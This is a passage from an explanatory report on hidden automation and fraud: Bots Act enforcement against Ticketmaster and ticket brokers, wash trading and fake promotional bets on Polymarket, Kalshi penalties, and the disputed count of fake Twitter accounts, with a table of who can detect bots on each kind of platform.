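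Live Nation answers that Congress wrote the Bots Act to help ticket sellers fight scalpers, and that the FTC has turned it against a legitimate resale business (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. et al*). In October 2026 the company called the case a "perversion" of the Act that punishes Ticketmaster for other people's abuse (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). A judge had ruled in September that Ticketmaster must face the lawsuit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, and the case is among those the company faces in 2027 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

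The cases against brokers have also continued. Key Investment Group, which the FTC sued, said the agency was misapplying the Act and threatening the whole resale market, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case because the Act isn't only about bots, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. This makes enforcement easier in one respect, because the FTC can pursue a broker for evading the limits without showing that software bought the tickets.

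In July 2026, the Georgia broker Elite Events and Tickets agreed to pay $300,000 over allegations that it had illegally bought and resold millions of dollars' worth of tickets (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). A penalty of that size may not deter others, because a broker who makes $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of paying $300,000 would expect to lose only $30,000.

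The largest broker case came in October 2026, when the US government sued REPS & Company, alleging that the broker had illegally bought 18.5 million tickets, including 7,624 to a single Beyoncé show, according to Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026). A fan who failed to get a ticket to that show could see that it had sold out and check resale prices, but had no record of who had bought the other seats.

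### Who can check other platforms

Poker players could investigate because they had data, they were losing money, and the site needed their deposits. On other platforms, at least one of these conditions is often missing.

| Platform | Who loses from hidden automation | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker site | Players | Their own hands and, with tracking software, many others | Report accounts, publish a list, take their deposits elsewhere |
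| Ticket seller | Fans | Sold-out events and resale listings | Complain to a regulator |
| Polymarket | Traders misled by false activity | Every trade and the wallets involved | Publish their findings or leave |
| Survey company | Researchers | The answers to their own surveys | Discard answers or change supplier |
| Social network | Advertisers and users | Public posts, and the results of their own advertisements | Stop advertising or leave |

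Sirolly and colleagues used Polymarket's public record to estimate its wash trading, but outside observers can't close wallets or get anyone a refund. The company also has an interest in looking popular. It paid dozens of people to film themselves making fake bets on copies of its website, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Ars Technica's *Polymarket's viral videos showed people winning big, but the bets were fake* (2026). This is a reason not to rely on the company alone to count bots and wash traders, though it isn't evidence that the company tolerates them.

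Kalshi, a rival prediction market that US regulators supervise, has published some of its penalties. It fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts, 2026). It also fined Kyle Langford, a candidate for governor of California, $1,000 and banned him for five years for betting on himself (GBH, 2026). Langford had announced his bet on X, so catching him was much easier than finding one operator behind hundreds of accounts.

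Social networks are harder to check, because outsiders can read the posts but can't see the devices, addresses and sign-in records behind them. The networks sell advertising, and automated accounts can add to the audience they report. Advertisers who pay to reach people have a motive to object, but each sees only a small part of the traffic.

Even someone who buys a whole company may not be able to establish how many of its accounts are fake. Twitter used to estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of the daily users it counted for advertising were false or spam accounts. Elon Musk disputed this figure in 2022 when he tried to withdraw from his $44 billion purchase. Twitter sued him, and he completed the purchase before the trial, so no court tested the estimate.
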